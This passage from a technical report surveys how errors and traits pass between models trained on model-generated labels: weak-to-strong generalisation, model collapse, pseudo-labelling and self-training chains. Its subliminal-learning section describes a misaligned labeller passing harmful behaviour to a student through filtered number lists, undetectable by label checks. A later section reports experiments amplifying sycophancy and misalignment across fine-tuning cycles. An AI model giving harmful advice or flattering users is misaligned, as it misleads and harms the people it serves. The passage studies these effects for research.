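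The developer can make the same comparison with less checking by running both checkpoints on all 1,000 items and asking a person to check only the 80 on which their answers differ. Where the answers match, both are right or both are wrong, so those items don't affect which checkpoint is better. The early checkpoint would be right on 50 of the 80 and the late one on 30, which gives the same 20-item lead as checking everything. This works best for short answers that a program can compare. With free text, almost every pair of answers differs in wording, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

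If nobody can check the labels, a second model can at least show how far they depend on the first. In *Maya a1* (2026), which tests a small classifier, models from the Qwen family wrote and filtered all the test labels. A model from another family, Gemma, labelled the same items without seeing Qwen's labels and agreed with 94.4% to 99.1% of them, depending on the task. The disagreements are a sensible place to look for mistakes, but two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and comparing their labels would not reveal it.

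Using a model to remove doubtful items from a validation set carries a different risk, because it might discard some of the items on which the checkpoints differ most. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) finds that tests in which a model must tell an acceptable sentence from a slightly altered one become easier for language models when a language model vets the items.

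## How a labeller's errors pass to the student in one round

If every checkpoint has learned an error, choosing among them cannot remove it. How much of a labeller's error the student learns depends on how easily the student can predict the mistakes and on what it knew before training.

### Why some errors cancel and others do not

Suppose a labeller sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 30% of them wrong at random. A student that has learned which reviews are similar in effect pools their labels. If it used the label of one similar review, it would be wrong 30% of the time. The majority label of five similar reviews would be wrong 16% of the time, and that of 25 less than 2%.

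Now suppose that 30% of the reviews are sarcastic and the labeller gets exactly those wrong. The labels are as accurate as before, but all the training reviews that resemble a new sarcastic one have the wrong label, so more examples only make the student assign a higher probability to the wrong label.

Neural networks don't literally count votes, and they stop pooling labels if they train long enough to memorise them individually. But OpenAI researchers saw the same contrast between random and systematic errors in a controlled test in 2023. They used simple classifiers that judged answers to science questions from numerical features computed by a GPT-4-family model. Each labeller saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the labeller's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the labeller. When the researchers instead trained the student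 on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the labeller's accuracy, it did far better than its labels. With both kinds of error present, the student ended up about as accurate as the labeller had been before the random errors were added, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

### Names in text

In most commercial projects, the labeller is a large general model and the student is a small specialised one. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* measures how closely such a student follows its labeller. The open model gpt-oss-120b marked names in the training texts, and the much smaller XLM-RoBERTa trained on those labels. The table gives F1 scores against correct labels. The last column gives the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is negative if the student does worse than its labeller.

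| Dataset | Labeller | Student trained on its labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 | −4% |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 | 8% |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 | −27% |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 | −49% |

On every dataset, the student scored within about three points of its labeller and 9 to 17 points below the student trained on correct labels. The figures for Wikigold are the least certain because the Wikigold test set has only 120 sentences.

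The student was capable of more. In a further test on NoiseBench, the team used the correct labels to find every token that the labeller had got wrong and left those tokens out of the loss. A student trained this way came close to one trained on correct labels, so the wrong labels caused most of the gap, and not a shortage of data. (The loss function that the study proposes has to guess which tokens are wrong, and gained 0.8 to 2.0 points.)

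Some kinds of mistake seem to pass to the student more readily than others. The overlap between the student's errors and the labeller's was 81% for names with the wrong beginning or end, 79% for missed names, 63% for names that were not there at all, and 55% for wrong types. Misplaced boundaries and missed names may pass on more often because they reflect a consistent reading of the task. For example, if the labeller always leaves a title out of a person's name, the student can learn that as a rule.

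Errors in labels written by people also did not average out. The crowd workers' labels for NoiseBench had an F1 of 63.3, and the student trained on them reached 67.3. This 4-point gain was the largest that a student made over its labels on this dataset, which fits the idea that mistakes vary more when many people make them. The student still scored 27 points below the one trained on correct labels.

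### Changing the labels to see which errors disappear

In the chess project *CHSM8*, the labeller and student had similar error rates, but this did not prove that the student learned its errors from the labeller. The developer got better evidence by changing the labels and training the student again. A program checked the descriptions of games for five kinds of false claim, such as a sacrifice that never happened.

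| Source of the training labels | Training labels with a false claim | Student's labels with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B and Apertus-v1.5-70B | 4.6% and 16.5% | 14–19% |
| Gemma-4-31B, only sets of labels with no flagged claim | 0% | 0.5% |

The Apertus model often invented sacrifices, and students trained partly on its labels did so too. The student trained on the cleaned labels made false claims roughly one-ninth as often as its predecessor, so most of the predecessor's false claims can't have come from an inability to read the game. The cleaned data kept 80% of the original, about 2.4 million sets of five labels each.

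Training on the full Gemma set averaged out the differences between Gemma's samples, but the false claims remained. Gemma's descriptions were sampled, so two descriptions of the same game could make different claims. The student always generated its most probable text, and its claims agreed with Gemma's slightly better than those in a second Gemma sample did.

The 0.5% covers only the five kinds of claim that the program could check. The developer also tried adding the Apertus labels that passed the check, but accuracy did not measurably improve. The developer attributes this to other invented claims that the program could not detect.

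### How a student can do better than its labeller

The name-finding student was smaller than its labeller. The OpenAI team studied students larger than their labellers, and these students nearly always beat the labellers. On language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the performance gap. The share recovered was close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest labellers, and usually about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer.

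To see how much of the labeller's error the students had absorbed, the team measured how often the two models gave the same answer. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and the labeller is right with probability a. Let r be the share of right labels that the student contradicts and w the share of wrong ones. Then

student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar.

The student gains accuracy relative to the labeller when it contradicts a wrong label and loses accuracy when it contradicts a right one. If a is the labeller's accuracy, and the student contradicts a fraction w of the wrong labels and a fraction r of the right ones, the student is more accurate than the labeller only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a). This threshold rises with the labeller's accuracy. If the labeller is right 70% of the time, the student must contradict wrong labels at more than 2.3 times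 the rate at which it contradicts right ones. If the labeller is right 90% of the time, the student must do so at more than nine times the rate.

If the labeller is right 70% of the time and the student disagrees with 5% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, the student is 74% accurate. The two models agree on 89% of the questions, well above the labeller's 70% accuracy, because the student still repeats most of the labeller's mistakes. The OpenAI team saw this pattern with ordinary fine-tuning on every type of task. They also found that larger students repeated fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones, although larger models have more capacity to fit them.

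One explanation is that a weak model's mistakes are hard for a strong model to predict. The team tested this by writing the labeller's verdict into each question, which made its mistakes trivial to copy. The students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. Their success on the original questions evidently depended on the mistakes being hard to imitate.

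Knowledge from pretraining also helps. The team had AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, label photographs for two newer networks that had learned to represent images without class labels. The newer networks reached 60.7% and 64.2%, closing 58% and 42% of the gap. They could already tell similar objects apart, so they mainly needed the labels to learn the name of each group.

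Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can surpass its labeller in three ways, using models simple enough to analyse exactly. In the simplest case, both models predict a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The labeller learns from n examples whose values contain random noise of variance σ², and the student learns from the labeller's predictions on new inputs. With at least d typical examples and no other constraint, the student would reproduce the labeller's weights exactly, mistakes included. But both models minimise

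average squared error + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where λ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. If the labeller's penalty is too weak, it has fitted some of the noise in its own training data. A student with a suitable penalty can shrink some of that noise away. The best penalty for the labeller is σ²d/n, which equals 0.25 if the noise has variance 1 and there are 500 inputs and 2,000 examples. If the labeller's penalty is already that strong, no student of this kind can beat it.

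The other two ways depend on pretraining. A pretrained student may start with features that suit the task, which lets it beat even a labeller with the best penalty. It may also know something that the labeller cannot learn. Moniri and Hassani give the example of a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and grammar as well as logical reasoning. A labeller that knows the language can teach it to a student that reasons better. Their proof covers a single training step, and they warn that long training on the labeller's output could make the student forget what it knew. These idealised models show that the mechanisms are possible, but not how much each contributes in a language model.

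Kopiczko and colleagues also found limits to a weak labeller when they trained Olmo3-7B on mathematical reasoning traces written by either Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-8B. Raising the number of weight updates from 6,400 to 25,600 lifted the best average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger labeller, but lowered it from 21.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one. Kopiczko and colleagues compare this result with the OpenAI students, some of which got worse the longer they trained on a weak model's labels.

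### Reasoning traces with wrong answers

A trace can contain one faulty step among dozens of sound ones, so a wrong final answer is a weaker sign of a bad trace than a wrong class is of a bad classification label. Kopiczko and colleagues split Qwen3-8B's solutions by whether the final answer was right and trained Olmo3-7B on each group separately, with 6,400 weight updates in every run.

| Passes | Distinct traces | Final answers in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
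|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | Wrong | 15.0% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 6,400 | Right | 13.3% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1,600 | Wrong | 30.2% | 27.5% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1,600 | Right | 27.3% | 26.0% | 10.4% |
| 16 | 400 | Wrong | 40.0% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| 16 | 400 | Right | 37.3% | 34.2% | 23.4% |

The students trained on wrong answers did better in seven of the nine comparisons, though most of the differences are small. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the 2.7-point lead on AIME 2024 after 16 passes amounts to less than one problem. Still, it is surprising that training on 400 traces that all end in a wrong answer did no obvious harm.

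Correctness may still matter, because the two groups of traces came from different problems. Qwen3-8B presumably failed more often on hard problems, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that attempts at these may help the student even when they fail. A student can also learn to finish its reasoning from a wrong solution as well as from a right one. A fairer test would compare the labeller's right and wrong attempts at the same problems, using ones it solves only some of the time.

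*Shape of Thought* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from training on traces that all end in wrong answers, and offers two explanations. Models may learn more easily from text written by a model than from text written by people, and many traces with wrong answers may be largely valid. The first explanation is supported by a test in which the team rewrote human solutions in a model's style and students learned more from the rewritten versions.

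Other evidence suggests that the useful part of a trace can be short. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut a reasoning model's traces wherever the model had stopped to check itself. They gave a growing number of these segments to a related model that normally answers briefly. When a partial trace was enough for the second model to answer correctly, it needed on average 27.5% of the segments and 11.9% of the tokens. For 68% to 75% of the problems, however, the second model's answers switched between correct and incorrect as the team added segments. Later reasoning could undo the benefit of earlier reasoning, so a trace that ends badly may still contain the useful step. However, the experiment only tested traces as hints and did not test the effect of training on wrong ones.

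In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) avoided the difference in difficulty by altering correct solutions to the same problems. They sorted a small model's real mistakes in school arithmetic into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted one of these mistakes into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data, which varied in the type and position of the errors and in the share of solutions corrupted, from none to all.

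The student solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts when trained on correct traces, but an average of 13.8% when every trace was corrupted. A mistake in the first equation did more harm than one in the last, which is consistent with the damage growing with the number of wrong steps. The worst results came from traces with correct working and a wrong answer. These contain few wrong tokens, but those tokens are in the answer, which is the part that is scored.

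The two experiments are compatible. Qwen3-8B's failed solutions were long and their errors varied, which left many sound steps to learn from. The corrupted arithmetic solutions were a few lines long, and in the harshest conditions every one contained the same type of mistake. A developer can't tell which situation applies from the final answer alone.

Misra and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training favours those that reach the correct answer. Accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of how many traces were corrupted, and the model with the worst starting point finished only 1.8 points below the one that started from correct traces. A student first trained on eight three-line additions, all with wrong sums, reached 69.3%, while reinforcement learning without SFT reached 35.0%. They conclude that SFT mainly taught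 the layout of a solution and reinforcement learning taught the arithmetic.

This second stage used correct answers to all 7,473 training problems. The result shows that trusted labels can repair the damage, at least for one small model and simple arithmetic. The damage remains if a developer stops after SFT, and this method can't be used for tasks that have no reliable answers to reward.

### Mistakes that the labeller and the student share

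A student that already knows the right answer may resist a wrong label, but one that would have made the same mistake has no chance of doing so. Suppose a student starts out right on 700 of 1,000 questions and the labels are right on 850. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 45 questions, and a student that learned from every right label and resisted every wrong one would score 955. If all 150 wrong labels fall on questions that the student also gets wrong, the same ideal student would score only 850. A student that copied every label would score 850 in both cases, so independent mistakes help only a student that can resist some of the wrong labels.

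Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) measured this overlap in *SIMIT*, using BAGEL-7B, a model that can both interpret and generate images. They compared several ways for the model to train itself without correct answers. Four existing methods reward answers that agree with most of the model's other answers, or that the model judges to be good. In SIMIT, the model instead invents a question similar to the one it faces, decides on the answer, and then creates an image to match. It can therefore produce a correct example without being able to solve the original question.

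Write L = 1 if the training signal for a question is wrong and M = 1 if the untrained model gets that question wrong. The overlap is

δ = P(L = 1 | M = 1) − P(L = 1 | M = 0),

the error rate of the signal where the model fails minus its error rate where the model succeeds. The four existing methods had values between +22 and +79 percentage points, so their wrong signals fell mainly where the model was already failing. SIMIT had a value of −6.5 points.

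After fine-tuning on examples it had invented, the model correctly answered 14.4% of the questions it had previously got wrong, and got wrong 2.0% of those it had previously got right. For the best of the other methods, the figures were 9.3% and 2.0%. Lower overlap may explain part of this advantage, but SIMIT's training signals were also wrong less often overall, in 12% of cases compared with 33% to 38% for the other methods. The other methods also used reinforcement learning, and another AI model judged which signals were wrong. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the overlap.

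A shared mistake can persist through training. On VizWiz, a dataset of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, BAGEL-7B often replied "unanswerable" when the photograph did show the answer. Under one majority-based method, this reply won the vote in 99.2% of training steps. Few steps changed the model, and 79.3% of those that did made the reply more likely.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

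A student can also pick up a trait from its labeller even when the labels contain no mistakes and never mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

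Harmful behaviour passed to the student in the same way. A labeller that had become malicious after training on insecure code wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to nearly one in ten ordinary questions, while students trained on a normal model's numbers almost never did.

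The effect largely depended on a shared base model. Lists written by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to a student built on Qwen2.5, for example. A simplified version of the paper's mathematical argument explains why. Suppose the labeller and the student started from the same weights, and the labeller's extra training moved its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the labeller's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the labeller's is

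Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore move towards the labeller's, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights than the labeller, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and this result is no longer guaranteed.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced most of the effect in its experiments to the few tokens where labellers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. The effect is therefore fragile, but checking each label for accuracy would not reveal it, because every label may be correct. A more direct precaution is to choose a labeller built on a different base model, but this is impossible in self-labelling,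 where the labeller and the student always share a base model.

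## What happens when a model is trained on its own labels again and again

A trained student can label the data for its successor, and a developer can repeat this cycle many times. Errors accumulate if each round adds more mistakes than it corrects.

### A simple model of the error rate

In the earlier example, each student kept 80% of its labeller's error rate and added two percentage points. A slightly more exact version, still an illustration and not a finding, counts new mistakes only where the label was right. Let e be the labeller's error rate, ρ the share of its mistakes that the student inherits, and ν the share of its correct labels that the student gets wrong. Then

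next error = ρe + ν(1 − e).

With ρ = 0.8 and ν = 0.02, the error rate settles from any starting point at

ν / (1 − ρ + ν) = 0.02 / 0.22 = 9.1%.

If students inherit every mistake (ρ = 1), nothing offsets the new ones, so the error rate climbs from 10% to about 26% in ten rounds and eventually approaches 100%. The table shows cases in between, all starting from 10% with ν = 0.02.

| Share of mistakes inherited (ρ) | Error after ten rounds | Error in the long run |
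|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.95 | 19.6% | 28.6% |
| 0.99 | 24.9% | 66.7% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 100% |

Errors therefore compound only if the model keeps making new mistakes and very few are corrected. Corrections can come from sources such as knowledge the student gained in pretraining or an outside check on the labels.

In practice, ρ and ν are unlikely to stay constant. The first student may correct the mistakes it knows enough to recognise and leave the harder ones to its successors, which would raise ρ. A student that learns from a near-copy of itself may also make few new mistakes, which would lower ν. If ρ reaches one and ν reaches zero, each student repeats exactly the mistakes of the one before it, and the error rate stops changing.

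### Confirmation bias

In pseudo-labelling, a network trains on its own predicted classes, and its mistakes can become permanent. Image researchers call this confirmation bias. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a wolf a 55% probability of being a dog. It labels the photograph "dog", and training on that label might raise the probability to 90%. The network then gives the photograph the same label again and is harder to correct.

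In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in networks trained on true labels for some images and on their own labels, updated after every epoch, for the rest. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with 4,000 true labels, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%. Adding mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and makes the network less confident, reduced the error to 7.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, mixup reduced the error from 48.5% to 41.8%.

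Mixup did not reduce the bias enough when true labels were scarce. With 500 true labels on CIFAR-10, the error was still 32.1%. A batch of 100 images contained about one true label, so the network's own predictions dominated the loss. Arazo and colleagues reduced the bias further by requiring a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that the bias gets worse with fewer true labels, and that much of it may arise early in training, when the network's predictions are least accurate.

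### Model collapse

Training a model repeatedly on its own labels can also narrow the range of what it writes, even if no single output is wrong. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare outputs disappear first, and later models may produce little of the original variety.

Random sampling alone can cause a model to lose rare correct answers. If a correct but unusual answer has a probability of one in 1,000 and the labeller writes 1,000 labels, there is a 37% chance that the answer never appears. If it doesn't appear, a student that matched the labels exactly would give it a probability of zero, and no later student could recover it from the labels alone.

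A bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) shows the same loss gradually. Draw M numbers from the curve, estimate their mean and variance, draw M new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeat. Each variance estimate is right on average, but in effect it multiplies the previous variance by a random factor, and errors in multiplication do not cancel. A 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original. The average logarithm of the factor is about −1/(M − 1), so after n rounds the typical variance is roughly

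original variance × exp(−n/(M − 1)).

With 100 numbers per round, the variance typically falls to 36% of the original after 100 rounds and to less than 1% after 500. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero for any fixed sample size. It shrinks more slowly with more data, and with 100,000 numbers per round, 100 rounds would typically remove only 0.1% of it.

Real models have two further sources of error that more data does not remove. A model may be unable to represent the original distribution, and its training procedure may not find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They trained each later model on its predecessor's continuations of the original passages.

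Fine-tuning on real text reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When the team kept no real text for later rounds, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When it kept a random 10% of the real text in every round, the increase was minor, although these runs also trained for ten epochs instead of five. Later models wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. The team used real validation text to choose which model to pass on, but this did not prevent the decline.

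### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the harsher of those two settings, each model's output replaced all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, where each round's output is added to the original data and all earlier output. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size for training the next model.

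Replacing the data raised the test loss for every model size and sampling temperature. The loss rose faster at the lower temperature, which makes samples less varied. Accumulating the data kept the loss steady or reduced it. The larger size of the accumulated datasets explains only part of this difference. Models trained on replaced data still got worse, though more slowly, when each round generated enough data to match the accumulated total.

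A linear model shows why. Suppose each round fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, then generates the next dataset from that fit with fresh noise. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is 1/i of the total in round i, so its noise changes the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total error then grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's.

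| Models trained so far | New data replace old | New data replace old, but each batch is larger | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Accumulation worked less well for image models called variational autoencoders. Their test error still rose slowly, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses. Accumulation also keeps everything in the first dataset. In the language experiments, a model had written the "real" stories, so any mistakes in them would have stayed in the training data.

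### Mixing in fresh data

Keeping old data is not the same as collecting new data. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, a statistical analysis from February, study a model that estimates the probabilities of the next token. In every round after the first, a share α of the n training examples comes fresh from the true source and the rest from the previous model. Let R₀ be the first model's expected squared error. The error in round t is then

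R(t) = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)² R(t − 1).

The first term is the new sampling error, and the second is the inherited error, which the fresh data reduce. This has almost the same form as the simple model above, and it also settles at a limit:

R₀ / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²].

With 1,000 examples per round and no fresh data, the error's limit is 1,000 times the first model's error, reached when the model gives all its probability to a single token. The limit falls to 48 times the first model's error with 1% fresh data, about 5 times with 10%, and 1.3 times with 50%. Even a small share of fresh data therefore prevents the worst outcome, but a chain with a fixed sample size never does better than its first model.

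If the dataset also grows from round to round, any constant share of fresh data eventually brings the error to zero. Without fresh data, the error never falls below the first model's, however much text is generated. Accumulating data across rounds limits how much the error grows, but if each round adds a fixed number of new examples, the error eventually starts to rise and can settle at up to 2.6 times the first model's.

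Bakshi and Chakraborty ran a small check with a GPT-2-style model trained on film plots. Perplexity rose sharply when the model trained only on generated plots, but did not worsen much with accumulation. One of the two schemes that added unused real plots improved the model over the rounds.

They also prove a more general limit. If later data contain nothing about the truth beyond what the first dataset contained, no use of the later data can beat the best possible use of the first dataset. But an ordinary training run may fall well short of that best use, so self-labelling can still improve a model by getting more out of what it has already learned. In the simplified networks of *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive generations can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of degrading, even without fresh data.

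### Whether a model's traits grow stronger

If a model flatters its users, a successor trained on its output might flatter them more. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits grow in this way: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's share price, and misalignment, which included giving harmful advice. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation has no further effect.

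In the SFT experiments, the team gave a model one of the traits by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. The model then answered open-ended requests for advice, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. That copy wrote the answers for the next cycle. Because every cycle restarted from the original model, the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait and the coherence of the answers out of 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model given the trait.

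Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. A small Qwen model trained on 24 examples of superstitious optimism did become more superstitious when each cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 initial examples the trait had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the team used different random seeds to repeat runs in which a trait had grown, sycophancy grew again in five of ten attempts and superstition in none of ten. When they also retrained the first model, neither trait grew again. Using 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle helped a trait persist but did not strengthen it. In one set of runs, bliss lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

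The team also had models write free-form documents, to imitate training on internet text. Of 270 trials with three of the traits and four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, only 12 (4%) showed amplification. The amplification was less fragile than in the trials with answers, and some cases recurred when the team changed the batch size or learning rate.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that makes a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest weights. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, traits grew in only one configuration, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

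Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. SFT copies its target imperfectly, so a trait tends to weaken, whereas their DPO runs pushed the model further from the original in every cycle. But the comparison changes the starting model as well as the training method. The main SFT experiments all restarted from the original model, so they do not show whether a trait would grow if a developer kept fine-tuning the latest student on its own answers.

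Amplifying a trait usually damaged the text. In one SFT run, the superstitious model reached nearly the highest possible trait score, but by then it was mostly repeating lucky emojis. The damage was harder to notice with DPO because coherence scores stayed fairly high, but in the example the team examined, the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth cycle. A developer who monitored only coherence might miss a trait that was getting stronger.

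All seven traits are attitudes or styles, and the team did not measure whether factual answers became less accurate. The results might differ for factual errors, because a cheerful tone can appear in every answer while a particular mistake appears in only a few. The experiments also used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait and single-turn prompts, so they are weak evidence about training at the scale of a leading laboratory's models.

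### How relabelling can correct random errors

Self-labelling can reduce error when the original labels contain random mistakes. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, analyse a simple version. A developer trains a classifier on unreliable labels, replaces every label with the classifier's own prediction, and trains again. ("Hard" labels name a class without giving its probability.)

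The first round of training averages out some of the random mistakes in the labels. The classifier usually predicts the right class for an example far from the boundary between classes, even if its label was wrong. The classifier's predictions for the training examples can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from, in which case the second round trains on better labels.

The method works only when the classes are well separated. In one simulation with widely separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With little separation, but the same number of examples and the same share of wrong labels, retraining did not improve accuracy. When the classes are close together, many examples lie near the boundary, where the first classifier is least reliable.

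The proof covers two classes that a straight boundary can separate, with each label independently wrong with probability p. It applies when p is close to one half and, ignoring constant factors, when the number of examples lies between

d/(1 − 2p)² × log[d/(1 − 2p)²] and d²/(1 − 2p)²,

where d is the number of input features. Below that range, the first classifier may be too poor to correct its labels. Above it, the classifier may already be accurate enough that a second round has little to add.

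Das and colleagues also tried retraining only on examples where the model's prediction matched the given label. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.4 points when the image labels had been randomised to protect privacy. It also raised a small language model's accuracy on news articles by 11.7 points.

A second round of relabelling would help less than the first. The first classifier's mistakes are no longer random, since they cluster near the decision boundary, where the next classifier is also likely to go wrong. Relabelling therefore helps mainly by removing random error once, and this does not correct a language model's systematic mistakes.

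### How unchecked samples can improve code

In the Apple experiment with unfiltered code, the model improved in a different way, since its labels contained no outside information. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-30B-Instruct's 12.9-point gain to how training changed its choice of tokens.

A "lock" is a position where the code allows only one sensible token, and a "fork" is a position where several approaches are open. A low sampling temperature helps the model avoid mistakes at locks but makes it try the same approach repeatedly. A high temperature makes it try more varied approaches at forks but also causes mistakes at locks.

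Mistakes at locks add up quickly. If a program has 200 locks and the model picks a wrong token at each 0.5% of the time, it gets all of them right 37% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, that rises to 82%. Cutting off unlikely tokens when generating the training samples teaches the student to avoid them, while generating the samples at a higher temperature keeps the reasonable options at forks closer to equal. The developer can then sample the student at a higher temperature with less risk of a wrong token at a lock.

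The results fit this explanation. The share of problems that the model solved in at least one of five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6% overall, and from 31.1% to 54.1% on hard problems. The overall gain was larger than the gain for a single attempt, so training had not reduced the variety of the model's solutions.

In a more extreme test, the team generated training samples at a temperature of 2 without excluding unlikely tokens. About 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and many others turned into gibberish partway through. The student still solved 48.1% of the problems at the first attempt, up from 42.4% before training. It can't have learned this from correct programs alone, which supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from reshaping the token probabilities. However, a second round of training would start with fewer unlikely tokens to remove, and it might begin to remove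 useful variety.

### Accuracy over many rounds

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, provide a direct measurement of accuracy over as many as 20 rounds. Their model, Gemma 4 E2B, receives only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". Each round has four steps:

1. A labeller, which starts as a copy of the student, writes problems on the topics, each with a worked solution and an answer.
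2. The labeller solves each problem again without seeing its earlier answer, and then solves a reworded version. The program keeps the problem only if all three answers match, and discards it if the student already gives that answer every time.
3. The student writes its own solution. The labeller, which can also see the generated solution and answer, gives its probabilities for every token the student wrote, and the student learns to match them.
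4. After each update, the labeller's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The third step differs from SFT because the student never directly copies the generated answer. The labeller receives that answer as a hint, which can have little effect on its labels if it conflicts with what the model has already learned.

Without extended reasoning, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 37.5% to 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven. It was 46.2% after both 12 and 20 rounds. This 1.5-point decline is about twice the variation between random seeds (0.8 points), but the peak may be slightly overstated because the team used MMLU itself to compare numbers of rounds. The gains did not continue through all 20 rounds, though errors evidently did not grow without limit.

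The slow-moving labeller was essential. When the labeller always used the student's latest weights, accuracy reached only 38.1%, hardly better than before training. The slow-moving labeller is a weighted average of many recent versions of the student, so mistakes in any one batch affect it less.

The team then turned off both filters and replaced some of the generated answers with wrong ones. The table compares their method with SFT on the same data. The untrained model scores 37.5%.

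| Answers replaced with wrong ones | SFT | On-policy self-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

Wrong answers did much less harm as hints than as targets. But these wrong answers were substituted in, and they may have been implausible to the model. A mistake the model makes consistently would seem plausible to the labeller and also pass the repeat-and-reword check, as Sick and colleagues acknowledge.

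They also say the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has. Another of their results is consistent with this. When the untrained model could reason at length before answering, it scored 69.9% on MMLU, and training then added only 1.2 points. The 10-point gain without reasoning may therefore come largely from ability the model already had but did not use when it answered directly. In one run that combined topics from three benchmarks, training also lowered accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems by 4.9 points.

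### Chains of different models

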